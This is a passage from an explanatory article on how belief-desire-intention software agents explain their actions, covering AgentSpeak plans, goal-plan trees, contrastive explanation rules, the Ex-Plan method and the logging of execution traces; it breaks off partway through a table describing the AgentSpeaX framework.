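# How BDI agents explain their actions to people through dialogue

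## What a BDI agent is and what people want when they ask it why

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using three kinds of stored data: beliefs about the world, desires (in practice, goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). Programmers have used this design in fields as different as air traffic management and e-health. The beliefs, goals and plans are stored under readable names, so a person can in principle ask the agent why it did something and get an answer drawn from the same data that produced the action. Giving a good answer is harder than this suggests. One approach is conversation, and *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) sets out rules under which a person and an agent question each other until they find the point where their views of events differ.

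### From Bratman's account of planning to a kind of program

The notions of belief, desire and intention come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1980s account of how people reason about what to do. *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey by De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, describes that reasoning as two steps. The first, deliberation, is choosing which state of affairs to bring about, given desires that may conflict. The second, means-ends reasoning, is deciding how to bring it about, and in practice that usually means adopting a ready-made recipe.

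An intention differs from a desire because it involves commitment. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* quote Bratman's example of playing basketball. A desire to play this afternoon has to compete with other things one would like to do then, but someone who intends to play has settled the matter and will normally just go and play when the time comes. Because intentions persist, an agent may be asked to explain an action several steps after it took up the plan. The beliefs behind the action may be the ones it held at that earlier point, and it may have dropped some of them since.

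Software engineers adopted a simplified version of the scheme. One early implementation, the Procedural Reasoning System, dates from 1987, and in 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak, a logic-based language for writing BDI agents. Jason, a popular platform, runs an extended version of AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak programmer supplies a set of initial beliefs and a library of plans, according to *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011).

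Desires are the part of the BDI model that implementations simplify most. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, treat desires and goals as the same thing because their kitchen robot takes on every task it has, and they note that BDI applications often do this. Most BDI agents also don't work out their own plans. In most implementations, the plans exist before the agent starts running, according to Agiollo and Omicini (2025) in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. Such an agent can report which plan it picked and which beliefs it based that choice on, but a person who wants to know why the plan contains those steps would have to ask whoever wrote it.

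### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, a 2026 paper, work with a household robot that fetches beer, adapted from one of Jason's own examples. One of its plans, in AgentSpeak, is this:

```
+!has(owner,beer)
    : at(fridge) & not available(beer,fridge)
    <- .order(beer,5).
```

Under this plan, the robot orders five beers when it gains the goal that the owner has a beer, believes it is at the fridge, and does not believe the fridge holds beer. The first line is the trigger, where `+!` marks the arrival of a goal to achieve. The second line is the context condition, the beliefs that must hold before the agent may choose the plan (Dennis and Oren call it the plan's guard). The last line is the body, the steps to take. In most of these languages, `not` means only that the agent lacks the belief, not that it believes the opposite.

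An interpreter runs the same loop repeatedly. Each cycle starts with percepts, which are pieces of information from outside the agent that add or remove beliefs. In the eighth cycle of Davies and Esfandiari's log, when the robot orders the beer, it has just arrived at the fridge and found it empty. It therefore gains the belief that it is at the fridge and loses the belief that beer is available there. It then picks an event to respond to, in this case the goal of the owner having a beer. Five of the robot's seven plans have this goal as their trigger, so those five are relevant.

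The interpreter then checks each plan's context condition. The fetching plan requires beer in the fridge, the plan for walking to the fridge requires that the robot not be there yet, and the two plans for carrying and handing over a beer require that the robot already hold one. Only the ordering plan is applicable, so the interpreter commits to it, runs its single step and starts the loop again. In the general scheme that de Silva and colleagues describe, an event from outside starts a new intention, while a subgoal adds its plan to the top of an existing one, so an intention can build up a stack of plans for smaller and smaller goals.

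Often several plans have their context conditions met, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. SimpleBDI, the small language Dennis and Oren built for their formal work, gives each plan a numeric priority and breaks ties at random.

### The goal-plan tree and the trace

Much work on explanation relies on two abstractions of a running agent. One is the goal-plan tree, which shows everything the agent could do: its goals, the alternative ways to reach each goal, and the steps in each way. The standard example, from *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, is about Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee.

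```
get coffee (choose one)
  kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available
      get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee
  office coffee, if Ann is in her office
      go to the office, get a pod, get coffee
  shop coffee, if Jo has money
      go to the shop, pay, get coffee
```

The tips of the tree are actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and conditions that hold after it. Everything above the tips is a goal, and the goal's type determines how the agent handles the branches under it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes five types. With two of them, the agent does every branch, either in any order or in a set sequence. With the other three, it does exactly one branch: any whose condition holds, the first in a fixed order whose condition holds, or the only one possible because the conditions rule each other out. The agent is free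 to prefer one available option to another only when it can choose any branch whose condition holds, so "I preferred it" can be part of the answer only for that type.

The trace is the time-stamped record of what the agent actually did. In simplified form, part of the beer robot's trace looks like this:

| Cycle | Entries |
|---|---|
| 3 | Belief added: the owner has asked for beer. Plan chosen: respond to the request. Goal added: the owner has a beer. |
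| 4 | Plan chosen: go to the fridge. Action: move towards the fridge. |
| 8 | Belief added: at the fridge. Belief removed: beer is available in the fridge. Belief added: beer stock is zero. Plan chosen: order beer. Action: order five. |

Researchers differ on how much a trace should record. Winikoff's trace lists only the agent's actions in order, and the rest of the information comes from the tree. Dennis and Oren record the agent's whole state at each stage of each cycle, and their example trace of a Mars rover that moves twice and drills once takes thirteen rows.

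### What people expect of an answer

People mostly explain what someone did on purpose by giving reasons, which Knobe and Malle define as the beliefs, desires and valuings in light of which the person acted. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opens a window. One can say that he believed someone was outside, or that he wanted to see who it was. A valuing, as the psychologist Bertram Malle uses the term, is a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome, as when somebody appreciates snow. In a BDI agent, a valuing becomes a stated preference for the option taken over another that was available, such as Jo's preference for real coffee over the coffee-like substance in the kitchen. Each belief, desire or valuing in an answer is called an explanatory factor.

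People seem to judge machines by similar standards. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), participants rated explanations of what a car had done. They rated explanations that gave a purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones (what would have happened if things had been different), and it made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving.

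An explanation that gives only the purpose can be unsatisfying, though. Wang, Calandra and Klös asked 33 volunteers from universities to read about a kitchen robot doing something odd and to rate six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. In one scene, the user tells the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher, but it leaves them on the table and goes to the dishwasher. Explanations that gave only the high-level goal scored 1.59 on average across the scenes, while those that gave the key circumstances (here, that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding things) scored 4.38. This probably differs from the driving study because the kitchen user gave the order and already knows the goal, while someone watching a car change lanes may not know why it is doing so. The survey was small and used written scenes rather than a real robot, but a gap of nearly three points on a five-point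 scale is unlikely to be noise.

The dishwasher scene also fits the best-known review of the subject, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that human explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. The user wants to know why the robot went to the dishwasher instead of the table, but will often not mention the table. The alternative, whether named or implied, is called the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) connects such questions with surprise. This agrees with the kitchen survey, in which each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. *Explainable AI* (2017), drawing on the philosopher Peter Lipton, points out that the foil also makes explaining easier, because the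 explainer has to know only what differs between the two cases and not the other causes.

Miller also found that explanations are selective. People pick one or two causes out of a very long list and do not expect the full set. The kitchen volunteers also preferred selective explanations. An extensive account of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88, half a point below the short answer that gave only the relevant ones. Explanations are also social, in that the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe already. A program that prints one fixed paragraph can't do that, because it has no information about what the listener is missing. Dennis and Oren argue for dialogue largely for this reason. When people explain things to each other, they skip what the listener already knows, and the listener's questions steer them to the part that needs explaining.

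### Why a readable program does not explain itself

Dennis and Oren doubt that BDI agents are as intelligible as their supporters claim, even though the agents already store beliefs and goals. Plans call other plans, often several layers deep. The low-level plans are too fine-grained to follow easily, and many rely on programming tricks that don't correspond to anything a layperson would call a reason. Dennis and Oren think understanding these plans may take about as much effort as debugging a program in any other language.

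Even the beer robot, with only seven plans, shows the problem. Its plan for walking to the fridge ends by posting the goal that the owner has a beer, `has(owner,beer)`, again, because that is how the programmer makes the robot go on to its next action. The literal answer to why the robot opened the fridge is that this goal was posted a second time, which is accurate but would tell people outside the project nothing. SimpleBDI uses a similar trick to run two actions in a row. The first plan adds a placeholder belief only to trigger the second plan, and a naive explainer would report that placeholder as one of the agent's beliefs about the world.

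Machine learning makes the record harder to read in a different way. Agiollo and Omicini count dozens of new frameworks a year that put learned models inside BDI agents, often to handle perception. If a neural network classifies the fridge as empty from a camera image, the trace shows that the agent gained this belief but not what in the image led to it.

### Who is asking, and whether the answer is the real one

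Davies and Esfandiari observe that a developer hunting a bug may be content with a plan number and a list of events, while an end user needs an answer in terms of things like beer and fridges. Miller argues that the experts who understand a decision model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation helps a layperson. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that a listener in a hurry may need a shorter reply, and that questions about the future require a different mechanism. The explainer can explain a past action by reading what the agent stored, but to explain why the agent will not do something, it has to run the agent's reasoning to see whether the goal is feasible.

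An investigator, for example after an accident, wants reason to believe the agent's answer. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) shows one way to provide it. Its method is allowed to mark a requirement as satisfied only if it can cite a supporting entry in the trace, so anyone can check the claim against the raw record.

The investigator wants a faithful explanation, one that states what actually produced the action. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) requires the answer to come from what the agent did at runtime, not from what its plans suggest it should have done. Suppose the owner asks the robot why it ordered beer instead of fetching one. "I prefer ordering to fetching" fits the action but is false, because the fetching plan was not applicable and so the robot never had two options to choose between. "I believed there was no beer in the fridge" is faithful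 even if the robot had missed a bottle, because a BDI agent acts on its beliefs whether or not they are true.

People don't reliably notice when an explanation differs from the reasoning that led to a decision. Sado and colleagues point out that some methods build an explanation after the fact without following that reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which the explanations people considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict what the system would do.

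These demands suggest an order of work for anyone building or assessing such an agent. The first step is to extract the reasons from the goal-plan tree, which an algorithm can do. The second is to keep a record of what the agent did, because reasons computed from the plans alone may not be the ones it acted on. The builder can then set the rules of the dialogue, choose the form of the conversation and word the answers for a particular listener. Next, the explanations should be tested on people, because Winikoff found situations in which a full explanation did worse than none. It makes sense to use the explanations for oversight, or to aim for appropriate trust, only after these tests. Appropriate trust is trust that matches how well the system deserves it.

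## Working out the reasons for an action

An agent can act only if many things are true of its program and surroundings, and any of them could go into an answer to "why did you do that?". *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021), by Winikoff and colleagues, gives an algorithm for picking out the ones that count as reasons. It takes the action, the agent's goal-plan tree and the trace of its past actions, and returns a set of explanatory factors. If the action isn't in the trace, the reply is just "I didn't". In 2026 Winikoff rewrote the algorithm as a short list of rules, which are easier to apply by hand, and extended it to contrastive questions.

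### The coffee tree in detail

Applying the rules takes more information than an outline of the tree provides. Each action needs its preconditions (what must hold before it) and postconditions (what holds after it), and each goal needs a type. Jo's coffee tree looks like this with all of that filled in:

```
getCoffee [one]
  if staffCardAvailable: getKitchenCoffee [seq]
      getStaffCard [one]
          if ownCard: getOwnCard
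              needs ownCard; gives haveCard
          if colleagueAvailable: getOthersCard
              needs colleagueAvailable; gives haveCard
      goto(kitchen)         gives at(kitchen)
      getCoffee(kitchen)    needs haveCard, at(kitchen)
  if AnnInOffice: getOfficeCoffee [seq]
      goto(office)          gives at(office)
      getPod                needs AnnInOffice; gives havePod
      getCoffee(office)     needs havePod, at(office)
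  if haveMoney: getShopCoffee [seq]
      goto(shop)            gives at(shop)
      pay(shop)             needs haveMoney
      getCoffee(shop)       needs at(shop)
```

The labels in square brackets are short names for the five goal types described earlier. A goal's type also determines what an answer includes about the branches the agent didn't take.

| Type | What the agent does | What the answer includes about other branches |
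|---|---|---|
| `all` | Every branch, in any order | Nothing |
| `seq` | Every branch, in a set order | Nothing |
| `one` | Any one branch whose condition holds | The conditions that failed, and a preference over each branch that was open |
| `sone` | The first branch, in a fixed order, whose condition holds | The failed conditions of the branches ahead of the chosen one |
| `xone` | The only branch whose condition can hold | Nothing, because the chosen branch's condition already rules out the rest |

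The 2021 version had a single kind of choice goal, which was later refined into `sone` and `xone`. If Jo's programmer had made `getCoffee` a `sone` goal that tries the office, then the shop, then the kitchen, an agent that ended up in the kitchen would explain that Ann was out and that it had no money. It couldn't cite a preference for kitchen coffee, because with money it would have gone to the shop.

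### The rules for each kind of factor

The desires in an answer are the goals above the action in the tree, except for choice goals (`one`, `sone` and `xone`). The algorithm drops choice goals because the branch below them is more informative, as in "I wanted kitchen coffee" rather than "I wanted coffee".

Some of the beliefs explain how the agent was able to do the action. These include the preconditions of the action and of every action before it in the trace, since the agent couldn't have got that far without them. The algorithm leaves out any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about. For example, getting coffee from the kitchen machine requires having a card and being in the kitchen, but the answer omits both because the agent has just fetched a card and walked to the kitchen. The beliefs also include the conditions attached to the action and to each goal above it on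 the path.

Other beliefs explain why the agent chose this branch over another. If Ann is out, the office branch is unavailable, which is part of the reason for going elsewhere. Valuings explain why the agent did not take a branch that was available. At a `one` goal, the algorithm adds a preference for the chosen branch over every other branch whose condition held.

Winikoff and colleagues also included two kinds of factor that the 2026 rules leave out. One is the preparatory factor, "I did this in order to be able to do that later". It applies to an action when another action needs its postcondition and can only come after it, as with fetching a card and then using the machine. The other covers failure. In their example, Jo sets off for Ann's office to get pod coffee, but she has left for a meeting by the time he arrives, so he goes to the shop instead. The explanation then includes his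 failed attempt to get pod coffee.

Leaving out failure could produce wrong explanations for an agent that retries, as many BDI agents do. The office was open when Jo made his choice, so the valuing rule alone would produce the explanation that he preferred the shop to the office, when he had tried the office first. The 2021 algorithm avoids this by excluding failed branches from the other rules and reporting them separately. Anyone using the 2026 rules with such an agent would probably want to restore that step.

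The whole 2021 procedure runs in linear time, so computing the factors shouldn't be a bottleneck even for large plan libraries.

### Six reasons for fetching a card

Suppose the agent got its own staff card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was not in her office. Winikoff derives six factors that answer the question "why did you get your own card?" In the notation, D stands for desire, B for belief and V for valuing, and the option after `<` is the preferred one.

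| Factor | In words | How the rules produce it |
|---|---|---|
| D: getKitchenCoffee | I wanted kitchen coffee. | It is the only goal above the action that isn't a choice goal. `getStaffCard` and `getCoffee` are both `one` goals, so they drop out. |
| B: ownCard | I had a card of my own. | It is a precondition of the action, and no earlier step supplies it. It is also the condition on that branch, but a set holds only one copy. |
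| B: staffCardAvailable | A staff card was available. | It is the condition on `getKitchenCoffee`, which is on the path to the action. |
| B: not AnnInOffice | Ann was not in her office. | It is the failed condition of another branch of `getCoffee`. |
| V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | I preferred my own card to a colleague's. | The colleague's card was an open branch of `getStaffCard`. |
| V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | The agent had money, so the shop was an open branch of `getCoffee`. |

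Each factor also carries a time tag, omitted here, because the agent's beliefs may have changed since.

The last factor is odd given Jo's preferences in the 2021 scenario, where he cares most about the quality of the coffee and the kitchen machine makes the worst of the three. With money and Ann absent, he would have gone to the shop. In the 2021 version, the programmer states such preferences by attaching a quality, a cost and a distance to each way of getting coffee. Under the 2026 rules, which need no such annotations, an open branch that the agent didn't take counts as less valued.

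That shortcut is safe only if the agent chooses by preference. SimpleBDI, Dennis and Oren's small language, breaks ties between plans at random. If a SimpleBDI agent chose the kitchen over the shop that way, the valuing rule would still produce "I preferred kitchen coffee", which would not be a faithful explanation. A builder should check how the platform chooses among open plans before letting it report any valuings. If the choice was random or came from the order of plans in a file, the agent should report that as the factor.

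### Earlier work used fixed patterns

Before this algorithm, Maaike Harbers and others built explanations from the goals and beliefs of BDI agents. As Sado and colleagues describe the approach, the agent keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, and on request a program selects which beliefs and goals to mention. The selection followed a fixed pattern, and *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, by Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, compared three such patterns: giving the nearest goal above the action, the belief that enabled the action, or the next goal or action.

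For Jo's card, these patterns would produce "I wanted a staff card", "I had a card of my own" and "I was going to go to the kitchen". All three are true, but none mentions the shop, Ann or the colleague's card, so someone who wondered why Jo was bothering with the kitchen at all would learn nothing from them.

Broekens and colleagues gave 30 users explanations of 11 actions by a pancake-making agent, with ten users per pattern. Giving the parent goal did slightly better on average, but the best pattern depended on the action, and such small groups are weak evidence for a ranking. The users also built their own explanations from the elements of the tree. From these, the researchers concluded that every action seemed to need at least one element besides the parent goal. For an action that was one of several options, they suggested adding the condition that enabled it and the condition on its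 parent. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found signs that single-factor explanations are too short.

Harbers's 2011 version combined the goal with the enabling beliefs. Winikoff and colleagues give its explanation for Jo getting coffee from Ann's office as "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room". This is better, but it still leaves out why he didn't use one of the other sources. The general algorithm includes that reason by checking every choice goal above the action, which makes the answer longer.

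### Naming a foil shortens the answer

An explanation with six factors is long for a question about a staff card. Most people who ask have a particular alternative in mind, called the foil, and Winikoff uses it to filter the full answer. The agent still explains why it did the action, but includes only the factors that help explain why it didn't do the foil instead.

If a person asks "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the filter removes the goal of getting kitchen coffee. That goal is above both actions in the tree and either card would have served it, so it can't explain the choice between them. The filter also removes the condition on that goal, that a staff card is available. In general, it removes every desire and path condition that belongs to a goal above both the action and the foil.

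Failed conditions and valuings need slightly different treatment, because somewhere above the action and the foil is the goal at which the agent decided between them. The filter therefore keeps factors from the closest goal that the two share, as well as from any goals below it on the way to the action. Here that closest goal is `getStaffCard`, so the preference for one's own card stays. Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee both come from `getCoffee`, further up, so they go. The action's own precondition, having a card, always stays. That leaves two factors:

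```
B: ownCard
V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard
```

Put into words, the agent had a card of its own and preferred using it to borrowing one.

The filter also removes the preconditions of earlier actions. The justification comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as is required and no more. The reasoning is that someone who asks about the agent's third action presumably wasn't surprised by the first two. This seems reasonable for a person who watched the whole sequence, but less so for someone who arrived late or picked an action out of a long log.

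For a `sone` goal, the filter also shortens the answer by keeping failed conditions only from the foil's place in the order up to the chosen branch. Suppose again that the agent tries the office, then the shop, then the kitchen, and someone asks why it chose the kitchen instead of the shop. The filter removes Ann's absence, which explains why the agent moved past the office but has nothing to do with the shop. The only failed condition left in the answer is that the agent had no money.

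There is no equivalent for `one` goals. In the coffee tree, for example, if the question is "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the closest shared goal is `getCoffee`, at the top. Nothing lies above it to remove, and getting the card was the agent's first action, so all six factors remain in the answer. Two of them, Ann's absence and the preference for one's own card over a colleague's, have no obvious bearing on the shop. How much a foil shortens the answer thus depends on how close the foil is to the action in the tree.

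### Which foils count, and what to do when nobody names one

People often leave the foil unsaid, so the program needs a list of foils they might have meant. Ideally, this list would contain every action the agent could have done instead of the actual one. Checking that directly would mean exploring the possible runs of the program, so Winikoff uses a test on the tree. An action is a valid foil if the closest goal it shares with the actual action is a choice goal, and if each of the two actions could come first in its own branch of that goal.

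Getting one's own card passes this test with three foils. The first is getting a colleague's card, which is the other branch of `getStaffCard`. The other two are going to the office and going to the shop, which are the first steps of two branches of `getCoffee`. The remaining branch of `getCoffee`, the kitchen branch, can start with getting a card.

For an unstated foil, the method computes the answer for each valid foil and takes the union:

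```
answer(X, no foil given) = union of answer(X, F) for every valid foil F of X
```

A factor is left out only if it is irrelevant to every foil the person could have meant. This rule is cautious, and in the coffee example the union still contains all six factors, because all six are relevant when the foil is the shop.

The definition also leaves some actions unexplained. Going to the kitchen can never be the first action of the kitchen branch, because getting a card comes before it. By the test above, it has no valid foils, so the union over its foils is empty. This makes some sense, because the agent chose between the kitchen and the shop before it fetched the card. But "why did you go to the kitchen?" is a natural question, and an agent that applied the formula literally would give no reasons in reply. A builder can fix this by having the agent give the full answer whenever the list of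 foils is empty.

### The length test on random trees

To find out how much a named foil saves in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. The settings imitated a published tree for making pancakes, which has 22 nodes, 14 of them actions:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a node below the root is an action | 0.5 |
| Maximum depth | 5 |
| Children per goal | 2 to 5 |
| Minimum size of tree | 20 nodes |

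For every action in every tree, the program generated a trace that included the action and set the conditions along the way to match. At `one` goals, it decided at random which of the other branches were open. It then counted the factors in the full answer, and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stopped getting longer, so the difference in length grew as full answers did. This makes sense because a full answer includes factors from every goal above the action and every step before it, while a contrastive answer depends mostly on the factors between the action and the point where it diverges from the foil.

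The random trees may exaggerate the saving. In the code that Winikoff published with the paper, every action has its own precondition and no action has a postcondition. Earlier steps can never supply what later ones need, so the full answer has to list a separate precondition for each action already taken. In the coffee tree, earlier steps would supply most of these preconditions, and the answer could omit them. However, contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees from the Intention Progression Competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics, so the saving is probably real even if its size is uncertain. The test used only named foils, so it doesn't show that the union over unstated foils stays short, and the coffee example suggests that it may not.

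### Ex-Plan finds the moment the alternative closed

Both versions of this algorithm need a goal-plan tree. Ex-Plan, Davies and Esfandiari's method, instead compares the text of two plans. The person supplies an event that happened and a foil, as in "Why did the robot order five beers instead of getting one from the fridge?"

Ex-Plan starts by finding the plan that produced the event, which for the beer robot is the ordering plan. It then searches the plan library for plans whose steps include the foil. If there are several, it picks the one whose trigger and context condition overlap most with those of the real plan, on the assumption that the person was thinking of something similar to what happened. Only one of the robot's plans includes getting a beer, so here the choice is easy:

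```
ordering plan: +!has(owner,beer), at(fridge),
               not available(beer,fridge)
fetching plan: +!has(owner,beer), at(fridge),
               available(beer,fridge), not has(beer)
```

The next step collects the conditions that the foil plan requires and the real plan does not. Davies and Esfandiari give the result as one condition, that beer is available in the fridge. Strictly, their formula also yields `not has(beer)`, the requirement that the robot isn't already holding a beer. That condition was true at the time, so it didn't block the foil plan, and the last step should remove it. In that step, Ex-Plan searches backwards through the trace, from the moment the agent chose the real plan, for the latest event that made each condition false. It finds that the robot stopped believing that beer was available in cycle 8. The explanation links that event to the choice of the ordering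 plan and then to the order itself.

For the same question, the tree-based rules also give the empty fridge as the reason, according to Davies and Esfandiari. Ex-Plan adds the particular event, which someone can look up in the log. But it has no valuings, so if no condition had blocked the fetching plan, Ex-Plan couldn't explain why the robot ordered instead. Explaining that choice would require the platform to record why it selected one plan over another.

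The method produced the expected answers in three small scenarios, with one question each. In one, a robot cleans the kitchen instead of the dining room, and Ex-Plan traces this to the robot learning of heavy foot traffic in the dining room and dropping its belief that the dining room was next.

Ex-Plan's output can be very literal, as in the third scenario, where a self-driving vehicle turns left instead of right because it has received information about traffic on the right. The blocking event that Ex-Plan returns is the removal of the belief that right was the chosen route. A passenger would surely rather hear about the traffic, which caused that removal. Ex-Plan can find such earlier causes only if the trace records which plan caused which change of belief. The tests all used the researchers' own agents and a small framework built to produce suitable logs, so it is not yet known how well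 Ex-Plan can match foil plans in a library of hundreds of plans.

### Contrasts between whole goals

People are sometimes surprised that the agent is pursuing one goal when it could be pursuing another. Winikoff's filter can't handle this if the two goals are the roots of separate trees, because no goal is above both and so neither tree contains a point where the agent chose between them.

Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023), in *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*, address that earlier decision. The underlying method comes from a master's dissertation by Jasinski (2022), in *Geração de explicações contrastivas para seleção de objetivos em agentes BDI*. In the agents it covers, a goal has to pass a series of tests before the agent acts on it. With each test it gains a new status, from active through pursuable and chosen to executive.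 Questions about goal selection then become questions about status, and they come in several forms. In a simulated world with a cleaning robot, one can ask:

- why the goal of mopping a certain spot is active instead of executive (a contrast between two properties, the "P" in the 2023 title)
- why sweeping one spot is executive while mopping another is only active (a contrast between two objects)
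- why replacing the mop was not executive at time 2 but was at time 6 (a contrast between two times)

A fourth form of question compares different goals at different times. To answer any of these questions, the agent must supply a history of changes to its beliefs and goals, the conditions that lead to each change, its preferences among goals, and a way to tell whether two goals conflict. The method traces a goal's status back to beliefs that don't depend on other beliefs, because those are the ones a user can do something about. For example, if the robot believes that its path is blocked, the user can move the obstacle.

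The result is a collection of minimal sets of conditions, each enough to cover everything in the question. Jasinski leaves open how to choose among them. The 2023 paper covers only the contrast between properties, and it stops at the set of beliefs that a later step would use to build the explanation.

Preferences are a weak point here too. If an agent picks its goals at random, Jasinski tells the developer to declare each selected goal preferred over those not selected. This lets the method work with any agent, but it builds in the same false preferences that the coffee rules can produce by accident.

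### When the foil is not the one the person had in mind

A contrastive answer is short because it leaves out everything that doesn't separate the action from the foil. If the program has the wrong foil, it may leave out what the person wanted to know. In one scenario that Winikoff wrote for a study with human readers, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation is that the first side is ready, the robot wants to cook pancakes, it wants to make pancakes, and it has a spatula. The contrastive explanation is only "I did this because I have a spatula".

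That answer suits someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake in the air, the foil the program used. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake now instead of waiting needs to know that the first side is ready, which the filter removed. Readers tended to prefer the full version, and Winikoff suggests this mismatch between foils as a plausible reason.

A scenario with a search-and-rescue drone seems to be another case. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. Winikoff's contrastive explanation uses charging the battery as the foil, and the only reason it gives is that the drone had not yet reached the station. People are much more likely to ask why the drone was flying there instead of guiding the rescuer, and only the full explanation includes the answer, which is the low battery. Readers preferred the full version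 here as well.

These answers are hard to catch in testing because every factor in them is true and follows correctly from the rules. A builder who checks explanations only against the trace will find nothing wrong. It helps to also compare the foil with the alternatives that people bring up when they see the behaviour.

Winikoff recommends having the user state the foil. Ex-Plan already requires this, but this assumes that the user can name the alternative in terms the program contains. A visitor to the kitchen may not know that tossing pancakes is one of the robot's plans. Taking the union over valid foils avoids guessing wrong among the alternatives in the tree, but makes the answer longer. A program could also list its valid foils and let the person pick one, or let the person find the right question through dialogue, as in Dennis and Oren's approach.

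Choosing a foil doesn't help if the person expected something the programmer never wrote a plan for. If someone asks Jo why he didn't have coffee delivered, he has no failed condition or preference to report, because the tree has no delivery branch. The accurate reply is that he has no plan for having coffee delivered.

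## Recording what the agent did so that the reasons are the real ones

A plan library shows what an agent could do and under what conditions, but not which plan it was running at a given moment, what it believed then, or what it had already tried. A faithful explanation needs a record of these things, made while the agent runs. Research on answering why-questions from such records began as a way to help programmers find bugs.

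### Why-questions as a debugging tool

Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed that programmers find faults in an agent by asking it why it behaved unexpectedly. The paper attributed an agent program's behaviour to the beliefs and goals from which the agent derives its choices, and to the rules that turn them into actions. Hindriks worked with GOAL, an agent language whose rules mostly pair a condition with a response, so the answer to "why this action?" consisted only of the rule's condition and the action's precondition.

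*Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) gave formal definitions for a language like AgentSpeak, where plans have several steps and can fail. It drew on the Whyline, a tool that lets programmers ask why something did or didn't happen when a program ran. The Whyline cut debugging time to an eighth for programmers using Alice, a language for beginners. Winikoff expected similar benefits for agent programs but did not test the method on users.

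The definitions rest on the principle that the answer to "why did you do this?" is an earlier point at which the run could have gone differently, so that "this" would not have happened. There are usually many such points, so the tool gives the nearest one, and the programmer can ask "why?" again about that. The chain ends at the initial goal, where the only answer is that the programmer specified it.

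To find these points, the tool needs a trace in which each step has a number, the beliefs that resulted from it, and a note of whether it succeeded. For each goal, the trace also stores the plans that were applicable when the goal arose. The answer for a step S then has four parts:

```
S was done because
    its goal arose at step N
    the chosen plan's context condition held at N
    each plan listed before it either did not apply at N
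        or had been tried and had failed
    every step before S in the chosen plan succeeded
```

Winikoff's example is an agent that must deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block to a drop zone, in that order. The run ends like this:

```
13  go to block b3 (blue)
14  pick up
15  new goal: deliver
16  go to block b2 (also blue)
17  pick up     FAILED, already holding b3
18  go to the drop zone
19  put down
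```

The programmer asks why the agent tried to pick up a block at step 17. The answer is that the goal of delivering arose at step 15, and the fetching plan applied because b2 was blue, blue was the next colour needed, and the agent was not holding b2. The programmer then asks why that condition held and traces one part of it back to the start of the run, finding that the agent had never held b2. This reveals the bug. The programmer had written a condition that the agent is not holding this particular block, when it should have been that the agent is not holding any block.

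A looser answer, such as "I was fetching the next blue block", would have sounded fine and hidden the mistake. The exact condition was useful because the program had actually checked it.

### What the plan library leaves out

Failure is one reason to keep a trace. At step 15 of the same run, the plans for fetching b2 and for delivering the block in hand were both applicable, but the delivery plan came later in the program. The agent used it at step 18 only because fetching b2 had failed. Someone who had only the plan library and the agent's beliefs might wrongly conclude that the agent preferred delivering b3 to fetching b2, which is the same kind of mistake as with Jo's failed trip to Ann's office.

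Repetition is another difficulty. The agent picked up three blocks before the failed attempt, each for a different reason, so "why did you pick up a block?" has no single answer. Recursion makes this harder because the fetching and delivering plans both end by posting the delivery goal again. One run of a plan can therefore be nested inside another, and the agent may have started each run with different beliefs.

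A builder can use these cases to decide what to log:

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A step number or time for every entry | The answer mixes up repeated actions. |
| The beliefs at each choice | The answer cites current beliefs, which may have changed. |
| The chosen plan, with its details filled in (b2 rather than "a block") | Nobody can tell which run of a recursive plan the action belonged to. |
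| The other applicable plans, including any that failed | A failed attempt looks like a plan the agent didn't want. |
| What decided between the applicable plans | The explainer has to guess whether it was a preference, the order of the file or chance. |

Explaining an agent's behavior still requires the plan library, because the trace records only what happened. An agent may lack a belief that the programmer expected because the step that would have added it never ran. Winikoff's method finds such steps by searching the library. The search can return many speculative answers, so Winikoff suggests giving them only on request, or when the agent never held the belief.

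### How AgentSpeaX builds an answer from the trace

AgentSpeaX, the 2026 framework by Winikoff and colleagues, applies the belief, desire and valuing factors from the earlier, timeless algorithm to real AgentSpeak plans and attaches a time to each factor. A question names an action and the time at which it happened, and five rules produce the factors:

| Factor | When it is part of the answer | Its time |
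|---|---|---|
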